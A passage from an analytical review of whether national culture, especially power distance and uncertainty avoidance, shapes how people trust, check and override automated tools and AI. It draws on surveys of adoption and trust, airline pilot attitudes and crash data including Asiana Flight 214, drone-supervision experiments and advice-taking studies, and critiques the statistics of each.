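Wealth alone could produce a correlation as large as the one for power distance. If two things are related only through a third, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with the third. To use invented numbers, suppose that PDI has a correlation of −0.5 with income per person, and that income has a correlation of 0.76 with readiness. The product is −0.38, the same correlation Komatsu and colleagues found, even though power distance would make no difference between equally rich countries. Komatsu and colleagues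 did not include income in their analysis, and they recommend that future studies do so.

An older study suggests that wealth may not explain all the differences in technology adoption between countries. *Cross-country differences in ICT adoption* (Erumban and de Jong, 2006) measured spending on information and communication technology as a share of GDP in 42 countries and computers per person in 49. Power distance and uncertainty avoidance appeared to be the most important of Hofstede's dimensions on both measures, even after adjustment for income and education. This is the best evidence that the two scores predict adoption between countries, but it concerns purchases of computers and other equipment about twenty years ago, not whether people override the tools they use.

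### Trust and worry in richer and poorer countries

Countries that score higher on measures of AI readiness can score lower on measures of trust in AI. Howell (2025), in *WEIRD?*, analysed a 2023 survey of 31 countries and found that people in countries with higher incomes and more education were less willing to trust AI, less likely to say they understood it, and less likely to expect it to change their lives. People in countries with more developed democratic institutions also had less positive views of AI.

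Since richer countries tend to have lower power distance, differences in wealth could make a high PDI appear to hinder AI in a study of readiness and to increase trust in a study of opinion. Howell offers several explanations that don't involve deference. For instance, people who deal with corrupt or inconsistent officials may prefer an algorithm. In established democracies, people may rely on regulation to judge what is safe, and regulating AI may affect how safe they think it is.

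India shows how hard these explanations are to separate. For *"Because AI is 100% right and safe"* (2022), Kapania and colleagues interviewed 32 people there and surveyed 459. About 79% of the survey respondents were willing to accept decisions made by AI. Kapania and colleagues call this "AI authority", meaning that people let AI influence their actions without adequate evidence of what it could do. Some blamed themselves when a system failed. India's PDI is 77, so this looks like the deference to automated authority that Chien and colleagues predicted for countries high in power distance. But India also has a much lower average income than the countries where most research on distrust of AI is done, and Howell's results would predict more trust there anyway. The study shows that some people treat AI as an authority, which the theory had only assumed, but a study of one country cannot show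 which of its characteristics is responsible.

In *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024) used survey answers collected from 7,855 people in ten European countries in November 2019. People in countries with a higher UAI were more likely to worry that there would be nobody to complain to if AI caused problems, and that it would be unclear who was responsible for accidents. They were no more likely to worry about discrimination. This pattern is plausible because the first two worries are about uncertainty.

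The result is less certain than a sample of 7,855 respondents would suggest. Wilczek and colleagues adjusted for each country's type of media system, which sorts the ten countries into five pairs, such as Denmark with Sweden and Poland with the Czech Republic. The estimate for UAI therefore depends only on differences within the pairs. Ireland and the UK have the same UAI, and the gaps between Denmark and Sweden and between Germany and Austria are six points or fewer. This means the result depends largely on the differences between Poland (93) and the Czech Republic (74) and between France (86) and Italy (75). Other differences between Poles and Czechs could have produced it.

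### Intending to use a tool and overriding it

None of these surveys recorded what people did with a tool's recommendations. Suppose a school introduces an AI tool that proposes marks for essays, and 10 of every 100 marks are wrong. One teacher who is enthusiastic about the tool reads every essay and corrects eight of the errors. Another, equally enthusiastic, approves all 100 marks without reading the essays. A third distrusts the tool but also approves all 100, because the school requires her to use it and to justify every change in writing.

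In a survey of trust or intention, the first two teachers would look alike and the third would differ, whereas in the school's records the second and third would look alike, with ten wrong marks each. If power distance made teachers both less willing to adopt such a tool and more reluctant to change its marks, a survey could detect only the first effect. A negative coefficient for adoption therefore does not imply a higher override rate.

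If uncertainty avoidance leads teachers to trust AI slightly more, as Viberg and colleagues found, they may override it less. That would improve their marking where the tool is more accurate than they are and worsen it where the tool is less accurate. In the OECD survey, teachers report whether they think AI makes recommendations that may not be appropriate or correct. A teacher who thinks so has a reason to check the tool's marks but may not have the time.

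Many of the physicians De Abreu surveyed had no access to AI decision support. They watched a short video about it and rated statements such as "Assuming I have access to the system, I intend to use it". Their answers are some evidence of how they felt about the idea, but they had never had to decide whether to reject a diagnosis the system proposed, with a patient waiting and a department head who would see the record. Airline pilots, by contrast, can answer questions about automation they already use on every flight.

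## Surveys and accident records of airline pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. An autopilot steers the aircraft along a route or holds its altitude, and an autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold a speed. Unlike a loan-assessment tool, these systems act without prior approval. Pilots accept their actions by leaving them on, and override them by changing the settings or taking the controls. But pilots still have to decide when to trust a machine, and they do so in similar aircraft and under similar rules all over the world. If pilots from different countries still treat automation differently, national culture is a more plausible reason than it would be for teachers or physicians.

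### What pilots think of automation

In 1997, Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt published a survey of 5,879 pilots in 12 nations. The pilots' answers on 11 statements about automation differed widely by nation, varying about four times as much across nations as across airlines. This is the best single piece of evidence that nationality matters to how people oversee machines.

Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues report in *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management* that pilots from high power distance cultures were more positive about automation and more likely to use it under all circumstances. They suggest that pilots in some cultures may treat the computer as a "high status, electronic crewmember not to be questioned". Chien and colleagues start from the same idea in their argument about automation as an authority. As with loan officers, though, heavy use may only mean that pilots think the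 automation works well.

Helmreich and colleagues also rank countries on two scales. One combines preference for automation with reliance on it. The other, the Command Scale, is their version of power distance for pilots, and covers whether juniors should question their superiors and how autocratic a leader should be. Seventeen countries appear in both rankings, and the rank correlation between the two is about 0.76. That looks strong until one splits the countries into two groups:

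| Group | Countries, from least to most favourable to automation | Rank correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lowest on the Command Scale | Switzerland, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Germany, United States, Australia, Italy, New Zealand, South Africa | 0.18 |
| Seven highest on the Command Scale | Malaysia, Philippines, Taiwan, Cyprus, South Korea, Mexico, Brazil | −0.04 |

The ten countries lowest on one scale are also the ten lowest on the other, but within each group of countries the relationship nearly disappears. Malaysia has the highest PDI in Hofstede's data, yet its pilots are the least keen on automation in their group. The rankings support a difference between two groups of countries more than a steady effect of power distance. The groups also differ in average wealth and individualism, so power distance, wealth or individualism could be responsible for the difference.

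### Rebuilding Hofstede's scores with pilots

Merritt then tested whether Hofstede's scores hold among pilots. *Culture in the Cockpit* (2000) used answers from 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries. She first applied Hofstede's own questions and formulas, then ran a second analysis that allowed different questions, which worked better. Its indexes correlated with Hofstede's at .87 for power distance and .68 for uncertainty avoidance. Squaring these correlations shows that the old and new indexes share about 76% of their variation for power distance and 46% for uncertainty avoidance.

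Merritt's better results are weaker evidence than a normal replication, which repeats the original measurement. They show that some set of questions ranks pilots' countries in much the same order as Hofstede's ranked IBM's. New questions are reasonable because one about an office manager may mean little to a pilot, but choosing them afterwards tends to inflate the correlations. With only 19 countries, a question unrelated to culture will have a correlation of about 0.46 or more, positive or negative, with any given index one time in 20. A researcher who tried 80 such questions would expect about four to reach that level by chance, and an index that combined them would correlate more strongly still. Chance is unlikely to explain all of a .87 correlation, but the true figure could be noticeably lower.

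Helmreich and colleagues could replicate uncertainty avoidance only after using new questions to redefine it as the belief that every situation needs a written procedure and that nobody should break an organisation's rules, even when doing so would benefit the organisation. They sensibly renamed it "Rules and Order". Like the CVSCALE, the new scale leaves out nervousness and plans to stay in the job.

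Countries also rank differently on Rules and Order than on Hofstede's Uncertainty Avoidance Index (UAI). The Philippines and the United States have similar UAIs, 44 and 46, but Filipino pilots score among the highest on Rules and Order and American pilots among the lowest. Taiwan and the Philippines are near the top of both Rules and Order and the Command Scale, so it may be hard to separate respect for rules from respect for rank in a pilot survey.

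Helmreich and colleagues expect pilots who score high on Rules and Order to deviate less from procedures but to be less creative in novel situations. If so, these pilots would disconnect an autopilot promptly when the manual requires it, but might hesitate if the autopilot fails in a way the manual doesn't cover.

*Difference in attitudes toward Crew Resource Management based on nationality* surveyed crews on NATO's E-3A radar aircraft about crew resource management, which is training in how to communicate and share decisions in the cockpit. Attitudes differed by nation on three of five questions, but the differences did not follow the patterns of Hofstede's indexes.

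### Answers that pilots share

Merritt concluded that national culture influences cockpit behaviour beyond the effect of professional culture. However, her data are questionnaire answers. Hutchins, Holder and Pérez (2002), in *Culture and Flight Deck Operations*, a white paper for Boeing, objected that nobody had yet shown that national culture affects what pilots do on the flight deck. They argued that answers about automation may repeat beliefs circulating in the profession.

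For a draft paper, *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, Hutchins's group put 15 statements from Earl Wiener's 1989 survey to pilots of Boeing 757s and 767s at a major American airline, and received 562 usable replies. The pattern of answers was very similar to Wiener's, although ten years had passed, the airline was different and the pilots had far more experience of automated aircraft. The pilots mostly agreed with one another on the same statements as Wiener's had, and split into two camps on the same ones.

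The group also interviewed pilots at another American airline who were about to train on the Airbus A320. Pilots with and without experience of automated aircraft voiced the same worries, such as losing their flying skills or having a computer overrule them. Those without experience must have picked up these worries from colleagues, magazines and training courses.

The group then used the interviews to predict how the answers to ten survey statements would be distributed, and got nine right. For instance, it expected pilots to reject the statement that they use automation mainly because the company wants them to, since pilots pride themselves on making their own decisions. The answers formed a single peak, as predicted. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had already looked at the survey answers and counted a "slight" split as a success.

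Helmreich and colleagues' own data strengthen the objection. Pilots in many countries denied that fatigue affects them or that emergencies impair their decisions, beliefs that Helmreich and colleagues call unrealistic. If pilots can be wrong about how they fly when exhausted, their accounts of how they use an autopilot also need checking against their behaviour.

Professional beliefs shared by pilots everywhere would not explain why their answers differ by country. But each country's pilots may have their own professional beliefs, which could come from airlines and training schools. Several American airlines had replaced a policy the draft sums up as "We bought it, you'll use it" with one that let pilots choose the level of automation. Surveys taken before and after such a change could show a shift in "American" attitudes within a few years.

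### Pilots raised across cultures

The effects of country and airline are hard to separate because most airlines recruit mainly at home. The wider research programme behind the pilot surveys covered 36 airlines in 23 countries, so at least ten countries must have supplied only one airline each. For those countries, researchers cannot tell whether a difference comes from the country or the airline. The pilots also flew 13 types of aircraft, and pilots with less capable autopilots may like automation less for that reason alone.

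Chan and Harris (2019), in *Third-Culture Kid Pilots and Multi-Cultural Identity Effects on Pilots' Attitudes*, raised these objections and surveyed 106 pilots at a Hong Kong airline whose crews hold 51 nationalities. They sorted the pilots by upbringing instead of nationality. Forty-seven had grown up in a Western culture with Western parents, and 21 in an Asian culture with Asian parents. The other 38 were "third-culture kids", who had spent a significant part of childhood outside their parents' culture, had parents from different cultures, or had attended an international school.

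The third-culture pilots resembled the Western ones in their attitudes to captains' authority and to rules, although more of them were ethnically Asian (18) than ethnically Western (13). Sorting them by passport or family origin would have put many in the wrong group.

Sorting people by origin can hide a real cultural difference as well as create a false one. Chan and Harris asked pilots whether their company expected them always to use automation. All 106 worked for the same company, but the average answer on a five-point scale was 4.30 among Asian pilots, 3.53 among third-culture pilots and 3.28 among Western pilots. This was the widest gap on any of the 59 questions. If the third-culture pilots had been sorted by ethnicity into the Asian and Western groups, and both subgroups had answered like the average third-culture pilot, the gap between Asian and Western pilots would have shrunk from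 1.02 points to about 0.61.

The answers also fit the idea that power distance works through management, with some pilots interpreting the same company policy more strictly than others. Differences in work history could also explain the answers. Only 14% of the Asian pilots had flown for another airline, compared with 94% of the Western ones. Most of the Asian pilots had therefore learned airline flying at this company and may have absorbed its policy more thoroughly.

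Asian pilots liked automation most and Western pilots least, with third-culture pilots in between, but the three groups did not differ in how much they relied on it. Reliance is closer than liking to what an overseer does. The difference in liking is also less certain than it appears, because the statistical test treated about 420 answers from 106 people as if each came from a different person. The question about company expectations does not have this problem, since each pilot answered it once.

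The oddest result is that two accepted measures of power distance put the same pilots in opposite orders. On Hofstede's 2013 questionnaire, the Western pilots scored highest and the Asian pilots lowest, the reverse of every earlier comparison. On the command scale in the same survey, the Asian pilots were the most accepting of autocratic captains, although all three groups disagreed with autocratic command on average. As an explanation, Chan and Harris suggest that Asian pilots who trained together at the airline saw one another as schoolmates. With only 21 people, the result could also be due to chance.

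### Power distance and crashes

Crashes at least record something that happened. Early studies found more accidents in countries with high power distance, but they did not account for wealth or weather. Enomoto and Geisler (2017), in *Culture and Plane Crashes*, tried to do so for 68 countries between 1970 and 2012. They fitted an ordinary regression, which for power distance came out as:

accidents = −2.1 + 0.000005 × flights − 0.0006 × GDP per person + 2.98 × weather + 0.498 × PDI

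Enomoto and Geisler measured weather as inches of precipitation in freezing months and used GDP per person as a proxy for the quality of airports, maintenance and training. The coefficient for power distance (PDI) was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.92. When they replaced PDI with uncertainty avoidance (UAI), the coefficient was 0.036 and not significant. Its interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.53, so an effect as large as the one for power distance is still barely possible.

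Taken literally, the model predicts five more accidents over 43 years for every ten-point increase in PDI, whether a country has 300 million flights or 100,000. Five accidents would be less than 0.4% of the United States' 1,335 but most of Suriname's seven. A model of accidents per flight would have made more sense. An increase of one standard deviation in power distance is associated with 0.06 standard deviations more accidents, compared with 0.98 for the number of flights.

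GDP is also a weak control for infrastructure. Enomoto and Geisler justify using it by its correlations with education, airport investment and airport maintenance, but these are only 0.19, 0.14 and 0.05. Whatever GDP misses could show up as an effect of power distance. The accident and flight data also don't quite match, because the accidents include military transports and corporate jets, while the flights are those of airlines registered in the country.

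Eleven Arab countries in the data have the same PDI of 80 because Hofstede scored the region as a whole. Their accident rates range from 2.8 per million flights in Qatar to 135 in Sudan, a 48-fold difference that the score cannot explain. Malaysia, which has the highest PDI of all, had 0.8 accidents per million flights, compared with 4.5 for the United States.

### Deferring to a captain and deferring to a machine

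In Enomoto and Geisler's explanation, a junior copilot who sees the captain make a mistake weighs the discomfort of correcting a superior against the danger, then hints at the problem or keeps quiet. Greater power distance increases the discomfort. The explanation does not involve automation.

A copilot may defer to a captain for fear of giving offence or getting a bad report, but neither fear applies to an autopilot. As with the junior doctor and her department head, deference to a superior can lead a copilot to rely on the machine too much or too little. If the captain has set the autopilot to the wrong altitude, a timid copilot may leave it there, which looks like blind trust in the machine. If the captain ignores a correct warning from the aircraft, the same copilot may ignore it too. Both errors raise the crash rate, but only the first is over-reliance on automation.

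The 2010 crash of Air India Express Flight 812, which killed 158 people, is an example of one person deferring to another. According to *Cockpit Culture Clash* (Pierobon, 2026), the official investigation found that the first officer tried to get the captain to abandon an unstable approach but failed to press the point. The investigation attributed this to the captain's authoritative style and the first officer's wish to avoid conflict.

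Harris and Li (2008), in *Cockpit design and cross-cultural issues underlying failures in crew resource management*, argue that flight decks and their standard procedures have a Western bias towards low power distance, and that this bias makes such problems worse. If so, part of what looks like a fault in the crew is a mismatch between the crew and the design.

### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three passengers died. A captain new to the 777 was flying, and an instructor captain beside him was in command. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), describes what went wrong with the automation.

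The aircraft was too high, so the trainee captain selected an autopilot mode he expected to bring it down faster. Instead, the aircraft began to climb towards an altitude the crew had set earlier. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode where it no longer controlled speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed, and the trainee believed the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. The crew realized they were low and slow at about 200 feet, but did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late.

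The trainee quickly overrode the machine when he saw it doing the wrong thing. But he misunderstood how the systems interacted, so he then relied on a protection that was no longer working. The NTSB blamed this misunderstanding partly on the complexity of the systems and on poor descriptions of them in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. AOPA, an American pilots' association, quotes the agency's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, as concluding that the crew over-relied on automation they did not fully understand. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that William Bramble, an NTSB investigator, called such over-reliance a "pervasive phenomenon" and hard to train away. Neither Hart nor Bramble treated it as a particularly Korean problem.

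Commentators gave culture a larger role. AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings* called cultural factors significant and noted that the trainee, briefly blinded by light, had thought it impolite to wear sunglasses beside his instructor. In Werfelman's *Crossing Cultures* (2015), the human factors consultant Ron Frey says Koreans defer to elders and superiors in a way that would be unimaginable in the United States or Canada.

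They had some basis for this. According to a line Werfelman quotes from the full NTSB report, deference "likely played some role" in the trainee's failure to abandon the landing, although the NTSB did not list it among the probable causes or contributing factors. The trainee had told investigators that he thought only the instructor could order this. However, deference to an instructor in the last seconds of the flight does not explain why three pilots failed to notice that the autothrottle had stopped controlling their speed.

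The deference can also be explained without Korean culture. Rosenkrans reports Bramble's view that the training flight made the trainee more deferential than normal, and that each captain thought the other was responsible for abandoning the landing, possibly because company policies were inconsistent. The trainee was also afraid of failing his training flight. But the first officer, the most junior of the three pilots, raised concerns about the rapid descent four times and neither captain replied, according to Wings' *San Francisco crash highlights cockpit culture flaws*.

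Asiana's rules may matter more to oversight than national culture. The NTSB found that the airline's policy emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. It concluded that more practice at flying by hand would probably have helped the trainee notice the falling speed and add power. South Korean pilots came third among the 17 countries in Helmreich and colleagues' automation ranking. Airline policies like Asiana's could produce that result even if Korean pilots were no more deferential to machines than other pilots.

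## Laboratory experiments that record what operators do

An experiment can remove some of the differences that make pilots hard to compare. Everyone uses the same tool, no airline policy governs how they use it, and a computer records each decision. The researchers know when the tool is wrong, so they can count cases of over-reliance instead of inferring them from attitudes. But most experiments leave out the boss, who matters a great deal in arguments about power distance.

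### Five drones and a target finder

Chien and colleagues tested their predictions about culture and automation with 120 students at one university each in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. All had gone to school in the country where they took part, and none had supervised drones before. Each student watched over five simulated drones, steering them away from hazards and from one another as they flew to their targets.

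When a drone arrived, the student saw a low-resolution picture and had to decide whether it showed the assigned target, such as a red car. A target finder marked the picture with a colored border. Red meant that the target was probably there, yellow that it might be, and green that there was probably nothing to attack. If the border was red or yellow, the tool also drew a box around the suspected target. Before deciding, the student could press "Check" to see a sharper picture after three seconds. She then pressed "Hit" to attack or "Safe" to call the attack off, and the screen showed whether she had been right.

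The records therefore show checking separately from following, unlike the bank's log in the loan example. They don't fully measure rubber-stamping, because a student who skipped the check could still have studied the blurry picture.

Chien and colleagues also varied the tool's reliability. Red and green borders were right 80% of the time for all students. Yellow borders were right 80% of the time for half the students, making the tool 80% accurate overall, and 20% of the time for the other half, making it 60% accurate overall. The students knew only that the tool was fairly but not perfectly reliable. Each student completed two ten-minute sessions, and in one of them the drones flew twice as fast, so decisions came up more often.

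### Equal agreement, unequal judgement

Chien (2016), in *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*, a doctoral dissertation on the same experiment, adds how often students followed the tool over whole sessions. These are the main results from the two works:

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation before the task (1–5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Checks per 100 decisions | 48 | 51 | 42 |
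| Decisions that followed the tool | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| Over-reliance | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| Under-reliance | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 80% | 76% |

Students in all three countries overrode the tool in about a third of cases. On red and yellow alerts, nationality had no statistically significant effect on how often they agreed with it, accounting for about 0.3% of the variation (eta squared = .003). Doubling the drones' speed accounted for 1.9%. Turkey scores 26 points higher than the United States on PDI and 39 points higher on UAI. If either score had a strong effect on overrides in a task like this one, some difference should have shown up among 360 students.

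Equal rates hid differences in judgement, as they did with the two loan officers who both overrode 3% of recommendations. The Turkish students agreed with fewer of the correct alerts than the other groups did, and with more false alarms than the Americans did. When the tool was 80% accurate, they got 78% of decisions right, so they would have done slightly better by always following the border. When it was 60% accurate, they got 75% right, far better than the tool. Encouraging them to defer would have improved their decisions with the more accurate version but made them much worse with the other.

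Much of the very large effect of the tool's reliability (an eta squared of .772 for agreement with alerts and .949 for agreement with correct alerts) comes from how agreement is measured. Suppose a student ignores the borders and identifies every target perfectly. With the reliable version, 80% of red and yellow alerts are right, so she agrees with 80% of them. With the unreliable version, and equal numbers of red and yellow alerts, only 50% are right, so her agreement falls to 50% even though she never responded to the tool.

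Agreement with correct alerts depends even more directly on reliability, because the unreliable version gives fewer correct alerts to agree with. The figures therefore can't show that reliability matters some 250 times as much as nationality. The comparison between countries doesn't have this problem, because students in every country saw the same mix of correct and incorrect alerts.

### Trusting least and checking least

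The Turkish students trusted automation least before the task and gave the target finder the lowest ratings afterwards, yet they also checked it least. Across the countries in this experiment, less checking went with less trust, whereas some earlier researchers had taken a lack of checks as a sign of trust.

Chien and colleagues suggest that the Turkish students relied more on their own abilities than on the warnings. That would explain the pattern, because students who trust their own judgment have as little reason to press "Check" as those who trust the tool. But the students may also have wanted to save time, since each check took three seconds while the other drones kept flying.

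The trust questionnaire covered how well automation performs, how it works, and whether it suits different situations. The Turkish students scored 3.53 on performance, almost the same as the Americans' 3.58. Their overall score was low mainly because they averaged 3.07 on the questions about how automation works, compared with the Americans' 4.02. If the Turkish students expected automation to be right about as often as the Americans did, it is less surprising that they checked it no more often.

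Neither PDI nor UAI predicts the order of the checking rates. Both scores put the United States lowest, Taiwan in the middle and Turkey highest, but the Taiwanese students checked most and the Turkish students least. A researcher who compared only the United States and Turkey could have concluded that high power distance reduces checking, while comparing only the United States and Taiwan would have hinted at the opposite, although that difference was not significant.

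Chien chose the three-colour system partly to study uncertainty avoidance, so the yellow borders allowed a more specific test. If people who dislike ambiguity try to resolve it, the Turkish students, whose country had the highest UAI, should have checked the uncertain yellow alerts most. They checked 42% of them, while American students checked 50% and Taiwanese students 52%. All three groups checked red alerts more often than yellow ones, even though red was supposed to mean greater certainty.

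The national difference in checking also depended on the tool's reliability. With the reliable version, the Taiwanese students checked 55 times per 100 decisions, the Americans 47 and the Turkish students 41. With the unreliable version, the rates were 47, 50 and 43 respectively, and the differences were not significant. The Taiwanese students checked less when the tool was worse, although a careful overseer should check more, and neither country score explains why.

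### After the tool fails

Chien and colleagues also looked at each student's decision immediately after the tool's first failure. Over-reliance was 33% among Americans, 34% among Taiwanese students and 45% among Turkish students. This is the largest difference between countries in how students handled the target finder's mistakes, but it comes from at most two decisions per student, one in each session.

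The difference did not last. Across all decisions that followed failures, Chien reports over-reliance of 20% for both Americans and Turkish students and 16% for the Taiwanese. The Turkish students still rejected correct advice more often, in 12% of cases compared with 7% for each other group.

How often students followed the tool is more relevant to the two conflicting predictions about trust and power distance, which are that people in high-PDI cultures will be slow to forgive a failure and that they will keep deferring. After the first failure, Americans followed the tool in 56% of decisions, ten percentage points below their average for whole sessions. The Taiwanese students dropped by two points to 65%, and the Turkish students by four points to 62%. The Americans, who had the lowest PDI, reacted most, which fits continued deference better than slow forgiveness. This support is weak because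 the difference between countries in how often students followed the tool was not significant (*p* = .08).

### A route planner that gives no reasons

The other drone tool, a conflict detector, produced a larger difference. When two drones were on course to collide, it could propose new routes, which the student accepted by clicking a button. One version proposed routes without explanation, while another also highlighted the conflict on the map to show what the new route was meant to solve. Only 30 students in each country used each version.

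Without the highlighting, the Taiwanese students accepted an average of 11.3 automatic route changes, the Americans 6.6 and the Turkish students 4.3. Highlighting the problem raised the averages to 14.7, 13.4 and 13.0, and the difference between countries was no longer significant.

Chien takes the Taiwanese result as evidence that people in such cultures accept recommendations they don't understand, and links this to automation bias. But accepting more routes doesn't seem to have hurt the Taiwanese participants' performance. Without highlighting, their average damage from collisions between drones was 12.5, compared with 14.2 for the Americans and 21.4 for the Turkish students, who may have relied on the tool too little. The PDI doesn't explain the order either, since Turkey has the highest score but its students accepted the fewest routes.

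The relationship between trust and behaviour also differed between the two tools. Among Turkish students, trust in the target finder was almost unrelated to how often they followed it (*r* = .06), but trust in the conflict detector without highlighting was clearly related to how many routes they accepted (*r* = .44). Among Taiwanese students, the correlation was significant for the target finder (*r* = .19) but not for the conflict detector (*r* = .17). Because trust was related to Turkish students' behaviour in the route task, the target finder results alone do not show that trust matters less in Turkey.

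### The students' own values

The students had also filled in the CVSCALE, so Chien could compare their own values with Hofstede's scores for their countries:

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's PDI | 40 | 58 | 66 |
| Students' power distance (1–5) | 1.73 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| Hofstede's UAI | 46 | 69 | 85 |
| Students' uncertainty avoidance (1–5) | 4.18 | 3.55 | 3.92 |

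Turkey has the highest PDI of the three countries, but its students scored lowest on power distance in the questionnaire. The United States has the lowest UAI, but its students scored highest on uncertainty avoidance. Chien attributes the mismatch to differences in age, education and gender between the students and Hofstede's IBM employees. Any explanation of the students' behaviour that starts from Turkish deference must account for the Turkish students' low power distance score.

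Participants' cultural values only weakly predicted their trust in automation before the task. Power distance had a correlation of .05 with trust, which was not significant. Uncertainty avoidance had a significant correlation of .13, but it accounted for less than 2% of the variation. Agreeableness, a personality trait that is not one of Hofstede's cultural dimensions, had a stronger correlation of .22.

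Combining three countries can also create a correlation that reflects differences between the groups. Within individual countries, uncertainty avoidance predicted trust significantly only among Americans (*r* = .21). The correlation was .12 among Turkish students and −.08 among Taiwanese students. Power distance did not predict trust in any of the three countries.

Chien infers that people, especially Americans, will tend to rely on automated help when uncertainty increases. This inference goes beyond the correlations, which involve students' trust in automation in general, measured before they had seen the target finder. The correlations don't show whether students who liked clear instructions checked or overrode the automation less once the drones were flying.

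### Squares, diamonds and a fallible AI

In *The Impact of Cultural Values on Human-AI Collaboration in a Decision-Making Task*, Schwanz, Lui and colleagues (2025) compared individuals instead of countries. They tested 103 people at one university in the American Midwest, 81% of them South Asian, and measured their values with Yoo and colleagues' scales. Participants saw a cluster of small squares and diamonds for three seconds and judged which shape was more common. In some trials, a large square or diamond surrounded the cluster as a distraction.

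Each person worked with an AI that was 80% accurate, with one that was 60% accurate, and alone. The AI's judgment appeared as a blue circle on a scale from certainty about squares to certainty about diamonds. Across 1,155 trials per person, participants were right about 93% of the time in all three conditions.

Participants must have overridden the AI often, and they were usually right to do so. The less accurate AI was wrong in 40% of trials and participants in only 7%, so they must have disagreed with it in at least 33%. For the 80% accurate AI, the minimum is 13%. Participants also had little to gain from the AI, since always following even the better one would have cut their accuracy from 93% to 80%. Their position was very different from that of a loan officer whose software is more accurate than she is.

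Power distance predicted speed but not accuracy. For each additional point on the scale, participants answered about 0.08 seconds faster, out of a typical 1.5 seconds. This was true with the 80% accurate AI and with no AI. With the 60% accurate AI, Schwanz and colleagues found no significant relationship.

The researchers suggest that people high in power distance may have viewed the AI as an authority figure and, when it was reliable, relied on it to decide more accurately and efficiently. The results don't support this well. These participants were no more accurate with the AI than anyone else, and they were faster than others by just as much without it, so perhaps they simply worked faster. For the results to support the authority explanation, power distance would have to make a bigger difference with a reliable AI than with no AI.

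The association between power distance and speed, with *p*-values between .02 and .04, could also be due to chance. Schwanz and colleagues examined five cultural values, four outcomes and nine combinations of AI and picture type, which makes 180 possible relationships. Even if culture had no effect, about nine would be significant at the 5% level. Because the tests are related, false positives would tend to come in groups, such as the same result for all three types of picture.

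Participants working alone answered about 0.10 seconds more slowly for each additional point of uncertainty avoidance, but uncertainty avoidance was not significantly related to speed when they had an AI. A second opinion may have helped hesitant people make up their minds, as the argument about wanting a definite answer would predict. However, this result only just reached significance, and uncertainty avoidance was unrelated to accuracy.

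The published results cover accuracy, speed and eye movements, but not how often each person agreed with the AI. Analyzing agreement would test more directly whether power distance reduces overrides, and the experiment must have produced the data for it.

### Advice from a colleague

Country differences are easier to find in how people use advice from other people. Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, asked 142 Chinese and 149 German students to estimate annual rainfall in 12 regions. For each region, students had three or six imperfect measurements and made an initial estimate. They then saw the estimate of a fictional colleague, who had a separate set of three or six measurements, and gave a final answer. The students knew that the colleague's estimate was a computer simulation of what an average participant would say.

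Schultze and Chen measured the weight each student gave to the advice:

weight of advice = (initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − advice)

If a student first says 1,000 mm, receives advice of 1,400 mm and settles on 1,160 mm, she has given the advice a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

The Chinese students gave the advice an average weight of 0.44 and the Germans 0.37. The ideal weight was 0.50, since student and colleague had equally good information on average, so both groups relied on the advice too little. Chinese students most often averaged their own estimate with the advice, while German students most often kept their initial estimate.

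The task corrects a flaw in an earlier comparison of French and Japanese students by Mercier and colleagues, who asked questions such as when the Empire State Building was finished. The Japanese students took more advice, but they also knew less about these subjects, so they had more reason to take it. Schultze and Chen instead used rainfall in an unnamed region, which is equally unfamiliar to everyone. They also checked that the Chinese and German students were about equally good at averaging their own measurements.

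China has a much higher PDI than Germany and a much lower UAI, so either score could explain the result, as could individualism, the researchers' main interest. They doubt that power distance mattered directly because the colleague had no higher status, although they note that Chinese students may have worked harder to please the experimenter. They find uncertainty avoidance a more plausible explanation because a second opinion creates ambiguity, and a person who dislikes ambiguity can remove it by ignoring the advice.

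This reverses the argument that an uncertainty-avoiding overseer will welcome a tool's answer because it settles the question. Both could be right if the effect depends on whether people make their own judgment before seeing the tool's. The rainfall students had already written down an estimate, so advice reopened a question they had settled. A loan officer who sees the tool's recommendation first has no earlier judgment to reconsider, and overriding the tool creates doubt for her.

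The Chinese students also distinguished less between good and bad advice. If every measurement deserves equal weight, the ideal weight of advice rises by about 17 percentage points when the colleague has six measurements instead of three. The German students raised the weight they gave it by nine points and the Chinese students by five. Greater acceptance of advice was an improvement in this task, but combined with less attention to quality it could lead people to over-rely on a poor tool.

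The seven-point difference in average weight should be interpreted cautiously. The German students were 24.6 years old on average, and the Chinese students were 19.4. Schultze and Chen also point out that in earlier studies, the average weight ranged from less than 20% to almost 80% among German participants and from 24% to 65% among Chinese participants. The choice of task and advisor can evidently change the average weight by much more than seven points.

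### Recommendations from a robot

The result for Chinese participants can reverse when the adviser is a robot. In *When in Rome*, Wang, Rau and colleagues (2010) had Chinese and American participants make decisions with a robot and recorded how much they changed their minds after its recommendations. The Chinese participants had more negative attitudes to robots and, as a result, relied less on the robot's advice. This does not fit well with the idea that people in high-PDI countries treat a machine as an authority, since China's PDI is twice that of the United States.

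The robot communicated explicitly with some participants and more indirectly with others. Compared with the Americans, the Chinese participants changed their decisions more when the robot was indirect than when it was explicit. Wang and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to heed a robot that behaves in ways their culture considers normal. If so, people in Shanghai could override a blunt tool designed in California more often than Californians do, even if both groups feel the same way about authority and uncertainty.

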